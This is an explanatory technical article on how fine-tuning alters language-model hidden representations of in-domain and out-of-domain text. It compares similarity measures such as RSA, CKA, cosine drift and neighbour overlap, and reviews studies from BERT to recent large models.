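# How fine-tuning changes a language model's representations of in-domain and out-of-domain text

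## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and what "in-domain" means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on a narrower dataset or task. The pretrained model, also called the base model, has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. A developer adjusts its weights until it does one job well, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. This changes both the model's answers and the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text between input and output. These numbers usually change more for text that resembles the training data than for other text. Engineers also use them to judge whether an input is unlike the training data, in which case the model's answer deserves less trust.

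### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but after a few layers its vector in a sentence about rivers differs from its vector in one about loans.

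Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, write *h*ᵢˡ for the vector of the *i*-th token at layer *l*. They studied a version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A 20-token sentence therefore yields 240 vectors, not counting those that enter the first layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states, or representations, and "embedding" usually means the same thing.

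Most applications need one vector for the whole text. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa place a special marker token before the text, and many researchers use that token's vector. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so the marker's vector can collect information from the entire text. Generative models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA predict the next token, and their attention runs only backwards. The first token's vector therefore contains nothing about what follows, so Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) used the last token's vector in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Researchers can also average all the token vectors with either kind of model.

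For BERT-style models, it seems to matter little whether a text is represented by its first token or by the average of its tokens. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used an untuned RoBERTa to tell newsgroup posts from seven other kinds of text, and the two methods gave almost identical results. On film reviews, the hardest of the seven, the first token scored 0.988 and the average 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After they fine-tuned the model, most of their tests came out slightly worse with vectors taken one step later, inside the part that produces the classification.

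### What fine-tuning adjusts

The classic recipe adds a classification head, a small new output component that turns the text's vector into one score per class. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log( exp(*f*ᵧ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ) )

Here *f*ⱼ is the score for class *j* and *y* is the correct class. The loss approaches zero as the correct class's score rises further above the others. At each step, the training algorithm computes how each weight in the head and in all the layers beneath it contributed to the loss, then adjusts that weight slightly. The formula has no term for the hidden vectors, but they change because changing them is one way to raise the correct class's score.

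Freezing the network and training only the head leaves every representation unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues tried this on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts under twenty topics. Their best head-only variant, which had some extra pretraining on the posts, reached about 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Training all the weights reached 86% after ten passes. At least for this task and this model, much of the gain came from changing the representations.

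Generative models can be fine-tuned without a new head, because they already output a probability for every token in their vocabulary. Liu and colleagues wrapped each sentence in a short template with a slot for the output, and trained LLaMA to fill the slot with the class name. If the tokenizer splits "positive" into "posi" and "tive", the probability of the label is the probability of "posi" given the sentence, times the probability of "tive" given the sentence and "posi". Only the label's tokens count towards the loss, so the model is not trained to predict the sentence itself. The task is the same as with a new head, but the objective has the same form as in pretraining.

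Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, is a choice about which weights to train, and it combines with either recipe. The developer freezes a pretrained weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices beside it, so that a layer computes

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has *k* rows and *d* columns, *A* is *r* × *d* and *B* is *k* × *r*, where the rank *r* is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, which Liu and colleagues used, *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. *B* usually starts at zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so the adapted model computes exactly what the base model computes before the first training step. After training, the developer can add *BA* into *W* permanently, or keep it separate and switch it off to recover the base model's vectors.

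Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and full fine-tuning can perform equally well while changing a model's weights differently. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, cites a 2025 result from Thinking Machines Lab that well-configured LoRA matches the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence of the same internal changes, and findings about representations under full fine-tuning, which most of the early papers used, need to be checked again under LoRA.

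### In-domain relative to what

A text is in-domain if it comes from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, regardless of what the base model was pretrained on. Uppaal and colleagues state this in a footnote. Merchant and colleagues apply the rule to a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. They use Wikipedia sentences as the out-of-domain comparison, even though BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia.

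"Domain" usually means a corpus from a particular source. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, argue that this definition is too simple because "medical text" may refer to research papers or to conversations between doctors and patients, which have little in common in topic or formality.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to classify reviews from a film website as positive or negative. If the model then receives a tweet about a film, the source and style are new, but the tweet is still positive or negative. Researchers call this background shift. A clause from a tenancy agreement also comes from a new source, but neither label fits it. A review from the original website that recounts the plot in the usual style, without judging the film, is a case of semantic shift because it fits neither label.

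Strictly, "out-of-domain" fits only the tweet and the tenancy clause, though people use it for all of these examples. The plot summary is in-domain text from a class the model wasn't trained on, so only the wider term "out-of-distribution" covers it. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between "near" and "far" cases. A question about the account balance is near for a model trained to recognise requests for a bank transfer. A question about the first American in space is far for a model trained on the sentiment of film reviews.

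Papers sometimes differ on which texts count as out-of-domain. IMDB and SST-2 are both collections of film reviews with sentiment labels, though SST-2's texts are much shorter. Uppaal and colleagues treat SST-2 as out-of-domain for a model tuned on IMDB, but when SST-2 is the training set, Liu and colleagues exclude IMDB from their out-of-domain texts because both are sentiment tasks. Comparing detection scores across papers therefore requires checking which texts each paper counted as out-of-domain.

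### How base models group text before fine-tuning

Base models' representations already group text by source to a surprising degree, although the models are trained without source labels. The standard evidence comes from Aharoni and Goldberg, who took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, EU legislation, translations of the Koran, and manuals and interface text from open-source software. They averaged the last layer's token vectors for each sentence. Without using the source labels, they then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They named each cluster after its most common source and measured purity, the share of sentences whose source matched their cluster's name.

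With five clusters, BERT reached a purity of 87.7%. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 53.7%. A classic topic model reached 24.3%, though it was trained on only these 10,000 sentences. Aharoni and Goldberg's explanation is that texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts, so a model trained to predict words from context places them near one another.

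Generative models did worse. GPT-2 reached 70.3% when Aharoni and Goldberg first compressed the vectors to their main directions of variation, and only 37.8% when they did not. They suspect this is because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Averaging probably makes the problem worse, since it gives the early tokens, which have almost no context, as much weight as the last one. The low figure therefore probably reflects the procedure as well as GPT-2 itself.

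A subtitle in which a character introduces himself as high priest of the boars was misplaced in the Koran cluster, and a line of EU law about viruses was misplaced in the medical cluster. Misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens against 20.5 overall. The software cluster contained 597 misplaced sentences, more than half of which included numbers. The clusters evidently reflect vocabulary, topic and style, so they match the sources only to the extent that the sources differ in these features.

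Those models are small and old, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) clustered texts from the Pile, a large pretraining corpus assembled from many sources. With most of the embedding models they tried, the majority of texts in a cluster came from one source, though their clusters were small, which makes high purity easier to reach. The purest clusters came from a 200-million-parameter language model that they had trained on the Pile. One of the two kinds of vector they took from this model is an average of the input-layer token vectors, which ignores word order, so much of the information about a text's source must come from its choice of words.

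For larger generative models, the evidence is more about a text's subject than its source. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities to four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The last token's activations differed by subject, with some overlap between mathematics and biomedicine. Their main measure, the standard deviation of the activations at each layer, was crude, and it showed no clear pattern for DeBERTa, an encoder model. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports separate clusters for the subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, throughout a model's layers, but this finding relies on a type of two-dimensional projection that tends to make groups look more distinct than they are.

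The grouping gets much weaker when the kinds of text are similar. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's frozen activations, to identify the genre of text given to Mistral-7B. On machine-written passages in five distinct categories, such as code and narrative, the best probe scored 0.98 out of 1. On real web text in eight registers, such as news reports, opinion pieces and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71, still higher than for probes on a copy of the model with random weights. When they plotted the same web texts with a separate embedding model, without using the labels, the registers largely overlapped. A probe can find a distinction between texts that don't form separate clusters, but a detector that relies on distance may miss it.

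Before fine-tuning, a model's representations already separate text from very different sources, but they may barely reflect the distinctions needed for a task. Uppaal and colleagues found that in an untuned RoBERTa, all twenty newsgroup topics sit together in a single domain cluster, which fine-tuning then splits by class.

### Distance, arrangement and novelty

How much fine-tuning changes a model's representations involves three separate questions. The first is how far the vectors move, which can be measured by comparing a text's vector in the base model with its vector in the tuned model. The second is how the vectors' arrangement changes, meaning which texts are close to which others. The third is whether, after fine-tuning, a number computed from an input's vector can still separate texts unlike the training data from texts like it.

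How far the vectors move, how much their arrangement changes and how well a detector works can vary independently. If fine-tuning only rotated the whole space by ninety degrees, the vectors would move a long way, but every distance between two texts would stay the same. A distance-based detector fitted to the new vectors would work exactly as well as before. If the film-review model's vectors hardly moved, except that the tenancy clause drifted into the region of the positive reviews, the average movement would be tiny, but the detector would fail on that clause. If the positive and negative reviews moved far apart while legal text stayed well away from both, the arrangement would change a great deal, but the detector would still work as well as before.

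## How to measure change in a representation space

Researchers measure how fine-tuning changed a representation space by running the same texts through the base model and the tuned model. For text *i*, a given layer produces a vector *x*ᵢ in the base model and a vector *y*ᵢ in the tuned model. Every measure for comparing the two sets of vectors leaves out certain kinds of change, and two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

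### How far each text moves

The most direct measure is the distance ‖*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖, the length of the line from the old vector to the new one. Typical vector lengths differ between models and between layers, which makes raw distances hard to compare. Many studies therefore use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) = (*x*ᵢ · *y*ᵢ) / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*y*ᵢ‖)

The cosine between a text's vectors before and after fine-tuning is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. One minus the cosine, averaged over the texts, is a common definition of representation drift. This measure does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so if training doubled every vector, the drift would be zero even though the texts would be twice as far apart.

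Distance and cosine both count a rotation of the whole space as movement. To discount it, a researcher can first look for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible:

minimise ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖

Here the rows of *X* and *Y* are the base and tuned vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, calls the distance that remains after the rotation the orthogonal Procrustes measure. Models trained from different random starting points need this alignment because their coordinates don't correspond, but a tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, so its vectors can be compared with the base vectors directly. The rotation can also matter in practice, since a probe fitted to the base vectors may fail on rotated ones.

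The centroid of a set of texts is the average of their vectors, and the centroid shift is ‖*ȳ* − *x̄*‖, the distance between the old average and the new one. It splits the movement into two parts:

average of ‖*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖² = ‖*ȳ* − *x̄*‖² + average of ‖(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) − (*ȳ* − *x̄*)‖²

The first term on the right is the movement that all the texts share, and the second is the rest. Dividing the first term by the total gives the fraction of the movement that is shared.

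Centroid shift misses movements that cancel out. If positive and negative film reviews move apart by equal amounts in opposite directions, their joint centroid doesn't move. A large shift can also be harmless. If the centroids of film reviews and legal texts move by the same vector, the gap between them stays the same.

### How the arrangement changes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids comparing old and new vectors directly. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair of texts in the base model, does the same in the tuned model, and correlates the two lists:

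RSA = corr( cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), cos(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ), over all pairs *i* < *j*

Merchant and colleagues used this version, with Pearson's correlation, in their study of BERT. They compared 5,000 tokens at a time, or about 12.5 million pairs. They warn that RSA can pick up signals that don't affect the model's behavior. To reduce that risk, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the results.

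RSA with cosines is unaffected by rotating the vectors or changing their lengths. Because Pearson's correlation does not depend on the overall level or spread of the numbers, RSA can also miss a change in how similar the texts are overall. For example, if fine-tuning linearly rescales the cosines from a range of 0 to 0.5 to a range of 0.8 to 0.9, RSA between the old and new representations is still 1, even though the texts' vectors now lie in a narrow cone.

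A shift common to all texts affects RSA computed from cosine similarities, because cosines measure angles from the origin and the shift moves every text relative to it. Euclidean distances don't change when all the points shift together, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, so RSA computed from distances wouldn't change either.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes common shifts by design. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The researcher first subtracts the centroid from every vector, separately for each model, and then computes

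CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to tabulate the dot products of all pairs of centred vectors in each model, and take the cosine between the two tables. The result lies between 0 and 1. Common shifts, rotations and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

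Kornblith and colleagues give a mathematical reason to count such a stretch as a change, even though the next layer of a network could undo it. With 500 texts and 768 dimensions, an invertible linear map can turn almost any 500 vectors into almost any other 500, so a measure that ignored all such maps would give almost every pair of models the same score. They add that training depends on the scale of different directions. For novelty detection, though, the stretch may be irrelevant, because Mahalanobis distance rescales directions by the spread of the training data and so stays the same once someone refits the detector.

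CKA can stay high while many low-variance directions change, because high-variance directions dominate it. It also comes out too high when there are few texts and many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 50 unrelated vectors are all nearly at right angles to one another, so the tables of dot products look alike even for models with nothing in common. Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimate, which matters most when there are fewer texts than dimensions. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicated or unevenly scaled features can also lower CKA, even between representations that match exactly under the paper's definition.

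A third approach looks only at each text's nearest neighbors. If *A*ᵢ is the set of the *k* texts closest to text *i* in the base model, and *B*ᵢ is the same for the tuned model, then

overlapᵢ = |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / |*A*ᵢ ∪ *B*ᵢ|

If a text's two lists of *k* = 10 nearest neighbors, from before and after fine-tuning, share five texts, they contain 15 distinct texts, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Averaging over the texts gives one score for the whole set. Researchers usually pick neighbors by cosine similarity, so shifting every representation by the same vector can change the lists, which can't happen with Euclidean distance.

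Neighbor overlap ignores how far away the neighbors are. Two clusters could move ten times further apart without changing any text's list of nearest neighbors, while a detector based on distance to the nearest training example might improve greatly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that if two models rank all the distances between texts in the same order, their neighbor lists are identical, but their CKA can still be low because the distances themselves differ.

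RSA and CKA give one score for a whole set of texts. Computing separate scores for in-domain and out-of-domain text, as Merchant and colleagues did with RSA, leaves out every pair made up of one text of each kind. These scores could therefore miss one set moving into the middle of the other if both kept their internal arrangement. Such a change would matter for a novelty detector, which depends on the gap between the two sets.

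One remedy is to pool the texts from both domains and score each one individually. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores a text by comparing how similar it is to each of the others before and after a change. In a pooled set, the others include texts from the other domain.

### An example with three points

Suppose the base model gives three texts the vectors *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (−1, 0). The cosine is −1 for *a* and *c*, and 0 for the other two pairs.

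Now suppose fine-tuning adds (3, 0) to each vector, giving (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 0). The cosines become 0.949, 1 and 0.949. The least similar pair is now the most similar, and RSA falls from 1 to −1, its lowest possible value. But the distances between points do not change, and CKA stays at 1. The nearest neighbor of *a* changes from *b* to *c* when measured by cosine but is still *b* when measured by distance.

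If fine-tuning adds (0, 3) instead, the vectors become (1, 3), (0, 4) and (−1, 3), with cosines of 0.949, 0.8 and 0.949. The points have moved the same distance, but *a* and *c* are still the least similar pair and RSA stays at 1.

The table adds two other changes: a rotation, and a swap in which *b* and *c* trade places.

| Change | Average distance moved | Average drift (1 − cosine) | Centroid shift | RSA | CKA |
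|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) to every point | 3.00 | 0.89 | 3.00 | −1 | 1 |
| Add (0, 3) to every point | 3.00 | 0.46 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap *b* and *c* | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.70 |

The swap is the only change that alters the distance between any two texts. It also moves the texts the least on average and doesn't shift the centroid. With thousands of texts, a common shift would rarely reverse RSA completely but could still lower it.

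If a study finds that in-domain text "moved more", the representations of those texts may therefore have shifted together, rotated together, or changed position relative to one another. Two studies of the same model can both be right even if one reports a sharp fall in RSA and the other reports a stable CKA.

### Disagreement in real models

Such differences appear in practice. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models of up to 7 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using a form of RSA that correlates the rank order of cosine distances. One minus this correlation averaged 25.1%, while one minus CKA averaged 12.9%. For Llama models the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%, but for BLOOM models they were almost equal. The gap also varied with the kind of text. The RSA figure was 2.37 times the CKA figure on factual prompts and 1.44 times on instructions.

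Raju concludes that CKA underestimates the change because a few high-variance directions dominate it. That is plausible, but the two percentages are on different scales, so the ratio between them doesn't show that CKA missed half of the change. The same shift in every prompt's representation would lower RSA and leave CKA unchanged. Each comparison also used only 50 prompts, which would push an uncorrected CKA towards 1.

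Another of Raju's tests made small changes to models' weights. In the cases where accuracy fell by less than one percent, the Procrustes measure raised an alarm 38.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the RSA-like measure. Whether those alarms were false depends on what the measure is used for, since the vectors may well have moved without affecting accuracy.

Similarity measures also disagree on vision models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how well similarities between vision models on one dataset carry over to another. The results from CKA and rank-based RSA were only moderately correlated.

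### Large movements with small effects

None of these measures shows whether a change in representations affects the model's behavior. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. Two experiments from 2026 also show that representational similarity and behavioral similarity can be only loosely related.

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, adapted Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to label toxic comments. They kept its weights frozen and changed only the context, by rewriting the instruction, training extra vectors at the input, or training extra vectors in every layer. As a control, they used a padded prompt of matching length that was not optimized for the task.

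Padding made the model worse at labeling, but the movement it caused closely resembled the movement from useful adaptation. At layer 6, a common shift accounted for 95% of the squared movement under padding and 96% to 98% under the three adaptations. At layer 18, it accounted for 48% under padding and 57% to 68% under the adaptations. The remaining movement was spread over a similar number of directions in all four cases.

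The amount of movement was a poor predictor of the labeling score. At layer 18, the padded prompt's vectors had an average cosine of 0.961 with the originals. Vectors trained at the input lowered this to 0.830, and those trained in every layer lowered it to 0.497, but both methods had almost the same labeling score, around 0.8 out of 1.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also added the common shift (the average movement) to the original model's vector at the end of the prompt. This recovered about 2% of the gain from adaptation, no more than a random vector of the same length did. When they copied the exact difference for each comment from one adapted version of the model to another at a late layer, they closed 83% to 92% of the gap between the two versions' next-token predictions.

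These results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy, because the weights never changed. A comparable control for fine-tuning would be a model trained for just as long on randomly shuffled labels.

In the main experiments of *DLLM-JEPA*, Nam (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. LLaDA-8B writes by filling in masked tokens in any order. Some versions were also trained to predict the representation of a heavily masked copy of a text from a lightly masked copy. Nam then measured drift on 100 passages from Wikipedia, which are out-of-domain for a model tuned on math.

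The additional objective increased drift by a factor of 1.36 in one training setup and 3.60 in a gentler one, but general ability held up. On the three tasks where Nam checked, loss on Wikipedia text rose 43% to 58% less than with ordinary fine-tuning. In the gentler setup, accuracy on 500 MMLU questions was 57.5%, compared with 57.4% for the base model and 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

These results support only the modest conclusion that the same amount of drift can come with different amounts of forgetting. The factor of 3.60 comes from a single training run, and on two other tasks, writing Python code and regular expressions, the additional objective hardly changed the drift. Forgetting still tended to increase with drift, with a correlation of 0.94 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with the additional objective. Each correlation is based on ten runs, so the difference between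 them could be due to chance. Nam also used plain cosines, so part of the extra drift may be a common shift.

Drift is more informative when a study has a suitable baseline. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. They tracked the drift of names from facts that the model already knew and that were not in the training data. Early on, as the model learned the format of the task, drift reached about 5% whatever the invented places were called. When the places had random identifiers for names, drift stayed at that level and accuracy on the known facts fell by about 2 percentage points. When the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", drift rose to about 11% and accuracy fell by about 10 points. Using the random identifiers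 as a baseline shows that nearly half of that 11% came from learning the format.

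## Evidence that in-domain representations change more

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning changes representations of in-domain text more than those of other text comes from a 2020 experiment on BERT by Merchant and colleagues. They compared tuned models with their base models, layer by layer, using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the texts' pairwise similarities before and after tuning. Representations of Wikipedia sentences changed much less than those of text similar to the tuning data. Later studies of larger models partly support this result, but some found clear changes in representations of text unrelated to the tuning data.

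### The BERT experiment

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks. In MNLI, which has about 433,000 sentence pairs, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other. In SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the model marks the words in the passage that answer each question. In dependency parsing, the model predicts which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on.

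In the first test, which used Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input had hardly changed in any of the three tuned models. The MNLI model's similarity to the base model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The final layer is a special case because its vectors depend heavily on the form of the output. MNLI's answer comes from the marker token alone, whereas the other two tasks need an output for every word.

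To see whether a task needs these changes, Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, which fixes their similarity to the base model at 1. MNLI accuracy held up well unless they froze the last two layers too. SQuAD scores dropped clearly once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen. The tasks follow the same order in the RSA results.

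A BERT cut down to its lowest three layers did about as well on MNLI as the full model, and five layers were enough for SQuAD. The shallow change may therefore be due as much to these datasets as to fine-tuning, since most MNLI pairs seem to need little processing.

The comparison between domains used sentence pairs from MNLI for the MNLI model, questions with their passages for the SQuAD model, and Wikipedia sentences for both. The top layers diverged from the base model on every kind of text, but much more on in-domain text. The in-domain examples came from development sets, which the models had not trained on, and using training examples instead made no significant difference. The larger change on in-domain text therefore extends beyond memorized examples to new text of the same kind.

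The 0.84 figure for the MNLI model comes from Wikipedia sentences, so it describes out-of-domain text. Using it as a measure of how much MNLI training changes BERT understates the change on MNLI sentences.

### What the Wikipedia control leaves open

Unlike the MNLI pairs, the control sentences came from outside the fine-tuning data and closely resembled BERT's pretraining data, which included English Wikipedia. Their stability could mean that fine-tuning has little effect on any out-of-domain text, or only on text that resembles the pretraining data. A second control, such as tweets or contracts, would distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for novelty detection because a novel input may resemble neither the fine-tuning data nor the pretraining data.

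SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, as does the control text, so the two share a range of subjects and a prose style. Those features can't explain why the SQuAD model's representations changed more for in-domain text than for the control. The remaining differences are the question, the separator that joins it to the passage, and the length of the input, so for SQuAD "in-domain" mostly means "in the format of the task".

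Merchant and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the paired input format. They repeated the comparison with single sentences, using only the premise (the first sentence of the pair) from MNLI and only the question from SQuAD, and found similar trends. The paired format is therefore not necessary for the effect. This evidence is fairly convincing for MNLI, since a premise on its own is an ordinary sentence, but weaker for SQuAD, because a question on its own still looks unlike an encyclopedia sentence. Testing the SQuAD passages without their questions would show whether representations of Wikipedia prose still change more when nothing marks it as part of the task.

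An RSA score is a correlation, so it depends on how widely the original similarities vary. Suppose the cosines between tokens have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one corpus and 0.1 in another, and fine-tuning adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both. RSA is then 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.89 for the first corpus and 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.71 for the second. The second corpus appears to have changed more, even though the amount of noise was the same. This effect could explain part of the gap between MNLI and Wikipedia.

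### Keeping the test texts the same

One way to avoid these problems is to measure the same texts every time and vary the training data. Kaplan and colleagues did this in the 2026 experiment with invented places. Representations of the names of real places kept out of training drifted about twice as far when the invented names in the training data resembled real ones as when the invented names were random identifiers. The held-out names were the same in both cases, so differences in length, format or original spread can't explain the result.

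The effect on accuracy varied gradually with how closely the invented names resembled real ones. Kaplan and colleagues made the realistic names by recombining fragments of real ones. They replaced one or two fragments of each name with pieces of random identifiers, which gave four levels of resemblance. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind of name was to real cities in the base model's last layer. This similarity correctly predicted how the kinds of names would rank by damage to accuracy after training on 10,000 invented facts.

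| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities, before tuning | Accuracy lost on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic names with two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic names with one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names but stayed at 4 points or below for random identifiers. The loss depended mainly on how close the new names were to the old ones, and the number of new facts made a large difference only when the names were close.

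These results suggest that fine-tuning changes a text's representation more the closer the base model already places that text to the training texts. They don't test the whole range of distances, though, because every input was a short question about which country a place is in. Even the questions about random identifiers were in-domain in format. The drift figures also come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar forgetting in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but forgetting is a change in answers, so it is only indirect evidence about representations.

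Kaplan and colleagues also examined whether the held-out names moved together or rearranged. Ordinary fine-tuning on realistic names changed the cosine between two held-out names by about 0.07 on average. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, changed it by only about 0.02. They conclude that the names reorganized instead of shifting as a block, but the cosines alone don't prove this, since adding the same vector to every name would change them too.

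The held-out names and the invented names also moved apart, with the average cosine similarity between them falling by about 0.09. This is better evidence of rearrangement, because a single shift applied to both groups would usually make them more similar. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model gathers the new names into their own clusters and pushes nearby old names aside.

Self-distillation also kept the drift of held-out names near the level seen with random identifiers, even though the model learned the invented facts at a comparable pace. Much of the disturbance to neighboring text is therefore avoidable.

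### How deep the change goes in newer models

Later work broadly supports the finding that fine-tuning changes the top layers most. In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) fine-tuned MPNet, a 12-layer model of BERT's size, on abstracts of machine-learning papers. They trained it to give similar vectors to two extracts from the same abstract, and scored each layer by how well an abstract's ten nearest neighbors predicted its subject class. Fine-tuning barely changed the score in the early layers and changed it most in the last few. Training only the last two layers worked almost as well as training all twelve. These scores measure how useful the representations are, not how far they moved, but the scores changed most in the same layers where Merchant's RSA measured the most change.

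Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four generative models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. CKA between the base and tuned models fell most in the later layers. The layers that changed most were largely not the ones the tuned models relied on. They estimated this reliance by calculating how much worse the output would be if a connection inside the model carried a signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked.

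This result need not conflict with the freezing results on BERT, where the layers that changed most were also the ones that needed to change. Freezing tests which layers have to change for the model to learn the task, whereas the corruption test shows which parts the finished model uses. A layer can be essential to the finished model and still change little if pretraining already made it good enough.

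Li and colleagues also found much larger changes in small models. They measured how far the attention patterns (which tokens each token draws information from) diverged from those of the base model. The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and no more than about 1 in Llama-2-7B. If size is the reason, results from BERT, which has 110 million parameters, probably exaggerate the change in large models. But the two Llama models also differ in generation and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

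*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 with the models they came from. The study ran 100 million tokens of biomedical articles through each model and recorded which neurons in the feed-forward networks were active. Here too the changes were small, and the patterns of active neurons differed only slightly between the original and medical versions. In Llama the difference rose sharply in the final layers, but in Qwen it rose and fell with depth, and in Phi it spiked near the input. Change is therefore often, but not always, concentrated in the final layers.

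The measure is coarse. A neuron counted as active if its value was above zero, so an active neuron that tripled its output would count as unchanged. Tanwar and colleagues also compared the patterns by edit distance, which can never exceed the number of neurons that switched on or off because it allows insertions and deletions. More importantly, they used only medical text for this test. The result suggests that even in-domain text can keep most of its active neurons, but it can't show whether representations of other text changed less.

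Their main tool was the tuning vector, which is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights:

*T* = *θ*(tuned) − *θ*(base)

Subtracting the whole tuning vector from the tuned model gives back the base model by definition, so we learn more from the vector's direction. For each weight matrix, Tanwar and colleagues calculated what share of the tuning vector's length lay in the main directions the base model's matrix already used. The share was 0.75 to 0.99 in the attention matrices, but only 0.20 to 0.46 in "gate" and "up", two of the three feed-forward matrices. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing directions in attention and adds new ones to the feed-forward layers.

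The shapes of the matrices may explain much of that contrast. In Llama 3 8B, a gate or up matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so its outputs can fill at most 4,096 of the 14,336 dimensions. Even a random change to the weights would fall mostly outside the dimensions those outputs fill. The third feed-forward matrix, "down", maps the other way and has almost no unused output directions. Its share was above 0.97 in every model. A random change of the same size would be a useful baseline.

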